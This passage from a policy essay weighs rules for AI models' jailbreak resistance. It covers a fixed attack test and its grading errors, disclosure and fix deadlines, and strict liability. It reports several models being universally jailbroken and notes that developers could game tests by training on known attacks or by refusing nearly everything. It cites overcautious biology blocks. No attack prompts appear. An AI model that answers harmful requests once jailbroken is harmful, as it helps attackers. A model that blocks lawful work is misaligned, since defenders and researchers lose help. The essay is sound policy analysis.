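- Nobody may know of a working jailbreak for it.
- It must pass a fixed attack test, here FAR.AI's, with no attack succeeding on 75% or more of the requests in any field.
- The developer must disclose its tests and safeguards, and fix reported universal jailbreaks by a deadline.

"Jailbreak" in the rule about known jailbreaks could mean any single harmful answer or only a universal method, so the table shows both.

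| Rule | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hazardous capability | Fail | Probably fail | Unclear | Unclear |
| No known jailbreak of any kind | Fail | Almost certainly fail | Fail | Fail |
| No known universal jailbreak | Pass, on public evidence | Pass only if OpenAI's fixes worked | Fail | Fail |
| Fixed attack test | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
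| Disclosure and upkeep | Can pass | Can pass | Can pass if xAI fixes the attacks | Can pass if Google fixes the attacks |

The capability rule gives the strangest result, because the regulator might remove the two best-defended models from sale and leave the two that cost least to break. Fable 5 fails because Anthropic considers the same model dangerous without its safeguards. Sol probably fails because, once jailbroken, it could find flaws and write exploits in long tasks. FAR.AI showed that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro would answer harmful requests, but not how much the answers would help anyone, so those two might pass.

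That could still be the right outcome if Grok and Gemini really couldn't help much. This is the only rule here meant to prevent harm even when every safeguard fails or a thief steals the weights. But a developer could fairly easily stay under a threshold by testing its model with poor instructions and tools, so the regulator would need its own experts, with access to a version of the model without safeguards.

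A ban on known jailbreaks would closely resemble a rule in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which will require many digital products to reach the market "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". Most of the Act's duties apply from December 2027. The rule is sensible for ordinary software because engineers can usually find and correct the faulty code. But a jailbreak rarely comes from a single faulty line of code, and Anthropic's fix for the Amazon bypass may not stop variations of that bypass.

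If the rule covered every jailbreak, it would ban all four models. If it covered only universal ones, it would help stop developers from leaving serious weaknesses open, but much would depend on whose knowledge of a jailbreak triggers it. Counting only the developer's knowledge would reward companies that avoid looking for jailbreaks, while counting anyone's would let a rival take a product off the market by publishing one. A developer could also pay researchers to stay silent, or argue that a method that works on 70% of requests isn't universal.

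FAR.AI's test sorts the four models cleanly and catches the weaknesses that an amateur could copy. A regulator who turned it into law would have to take its grading errors seriously, however. The automated graders missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks and wrongly counted 2.3% of failures. If those rates held for every attack, one that truly worked on a share $r$ of requests would on average score

$$0.764\,r+0.023\,(1-r)$$

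An attack that worked on 90% of requests would score only about 69%, so the model would pass. To reach the 75% threshold, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests. The hundreds of universal jailbreaks that FAR.AI found for Grok and Gemini were presumably very reliable, or the graders made fewer mistakes on them. A legal test would need either a lower threshold or people to check borderline results.

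Developers could game the test by training on the known attacks or by making the model refuse nearly everything. To catch this, the regulator could keep some attacks secret, change them regularly and measure how many harmless requests the model refuses. These changes would help, but they would make the test less fixed. King gives a related reason not to put technical standards into statute: criteria that suit today's models will be wrong for later ones. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI suggests a more modest use for such a test, as a common reference in international negotiations.

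All four models, including the two that failed FAR.AI's test, could pass a rule on disclosure and upkeep if their developers published the results and fixed the weaknesses in time. The benefit of such a rule depends mostly on the deadline for fixes. Suppose attackers find a new universal jailbreak 60 days after each fix. If the developer takes two days to notice and close it, the model is vulnerable about 3% of the time, compared with 33% if the developer takes 30 days. A law that lets developers set their own deadlines, as SB 53 effectively does, gives up most of this benefit.

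The rule would do little about an attack that succeeds on the first day, or about a jailbreak that its finder keeps secret. A developer could also comply by blocking the exact prompt in a report but not close variants of it. To catch this, someone independent would have to attack the repaired version, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that the methods needed for outside audits and severe-risk evaluations don't fully exist yet. The warning was about a federal framework proposed by OpenAI, but the FRONTIER Act's verifiers would need the same methods.

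### Making the developer answer for the result

A strict duty would make the developer responsible whenever someone jailbroke its model and used it to cause serious harm, however careful the developer had been. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues for something close to this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Under ordinary negligence law, an injured person has to show what precaution the company should have taken. That is very hard when the company knows far more about its safeguards than any outsider and experts disagree about what good safeguards look like. Under strict liability, the company has to decide which precautions are worth paying for, because it bears the loss if it gets this wrong.

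FAR.AI's results strengthen this argument. Two developers had left weaknesses that their competitors already knew how to fix, and US law at the time gave them little reason to hurry. Under a strict duty, nobody would also have to define "sufficiently robust" in advance, and a developer couldn't defend itself by showing that it had followed a policy document.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. It makes manufacturers compensate people for injury or property damage caused by a defect, without proof of negligence. A manufacturer can't reduce what it owes the victim merely because a third party, such as a hacker, contributed to the harm. But the victim still has to show that the product lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. No court has decided whether a model lacks that safety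 because it can be jailbroken, when its developer has said publicly that jailbreaks are inevitable.

Liability works poorly for the largest harms, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a model creates a 1% chance per year of a disaster costing $1 trillion, which is an expected cost of $10 billion a year. A developer worth $100 billion stands to lose at most $1 billion a year on average, so it will spend too little on preventing the disaster even if it is certain to be found liable. Weil proposes extra damages in smaller cases that could easily have been catastrophic. That gives the developer a reason to act before the disaster, but only if smaller cases come first and victims can trace them to the model.

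The government could forbid a model's release unless the developer guarantees that it will resist every jailbreak. Such a duty wouldn't depend on anyone's ability to pay, but it would fail because no developer can guarantee this for a capable model. The duty would in effect ban capable models. Legislators may have good reasons to want such a ban for some abilities, but the law should then state the ban explicitly and specify which abilities it covers. Otherwise every developer would be in breach from the first day, and officials could choose whom to punish.

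A strict duty would also push developers to block anything doubtful. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes this objection even to a milder federal bill based on licensed verifiers. It expects high compliance costs and zealous audits to make companies allow less lawful speech. Fable 5's early biology blocks suggest that the worry is realistic, since Anthropic imposed them without any such law. Those harmed would include people who defend software or develop medicines.

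Courts may refuse to enforce vague duties. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order that told LabMD, a medical testing company, to maintain a reasonable data security programme. The court held that the order was too indefinite to enforce because it didn't identify any particular act the company had to stop. An order that told a developer to make its model "adequately resistant to jailbreaks" could fail for the same reason. An order to close a named weakness by a given date would be much less likely to be thrown out.

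Legal scholars have spent decades on a similar problem in ordinary software, which also can't be made perfect. Bryan Choi's *Crashworthy Code* (2019) proposes a solution from car safety. American courts once held that car makers had no duty to protect people in a collision, because crashing wasn't a car's intended use. From the late 1960s, courts increasingly required makers to design for crashes because they were foreseeable. Choi wants courts to apply the same approach to software and ask whether its maker limited the harm from failures it couldn't prevent.

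For a closed model, that would mean judging the developer on how soon it noticed a jailbreak, how much an attacker could do in the meantime and how quickly it responded. This approach suits biological misuse better than cyberattacks, which may do their harm before the developer notices.

In *Standards for Software Liability* (2024), published on the legal site Lawfare, Jim Dempsey proposes holding software makers liable for well-known mistakes that they had no excuse for making. For flaws that are harder to find, a maker could escape liability by showing that it had followed good development practices.

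Applied to jailbreaks, this approach would have made xAI and Google answer for harm done through the publicly known techniques that FAR.AI used, while OpenAI could have defended itself over an attack that only the UK institute's experts could devise. The minimum standard would have to rise as attackers learned, and someone would have to keep the list of inexcusable weaknesses up to date. FAR.AI has drawn up such a list, but it is a private nonprofit, and no US or EU law yet gives the list any legal force.
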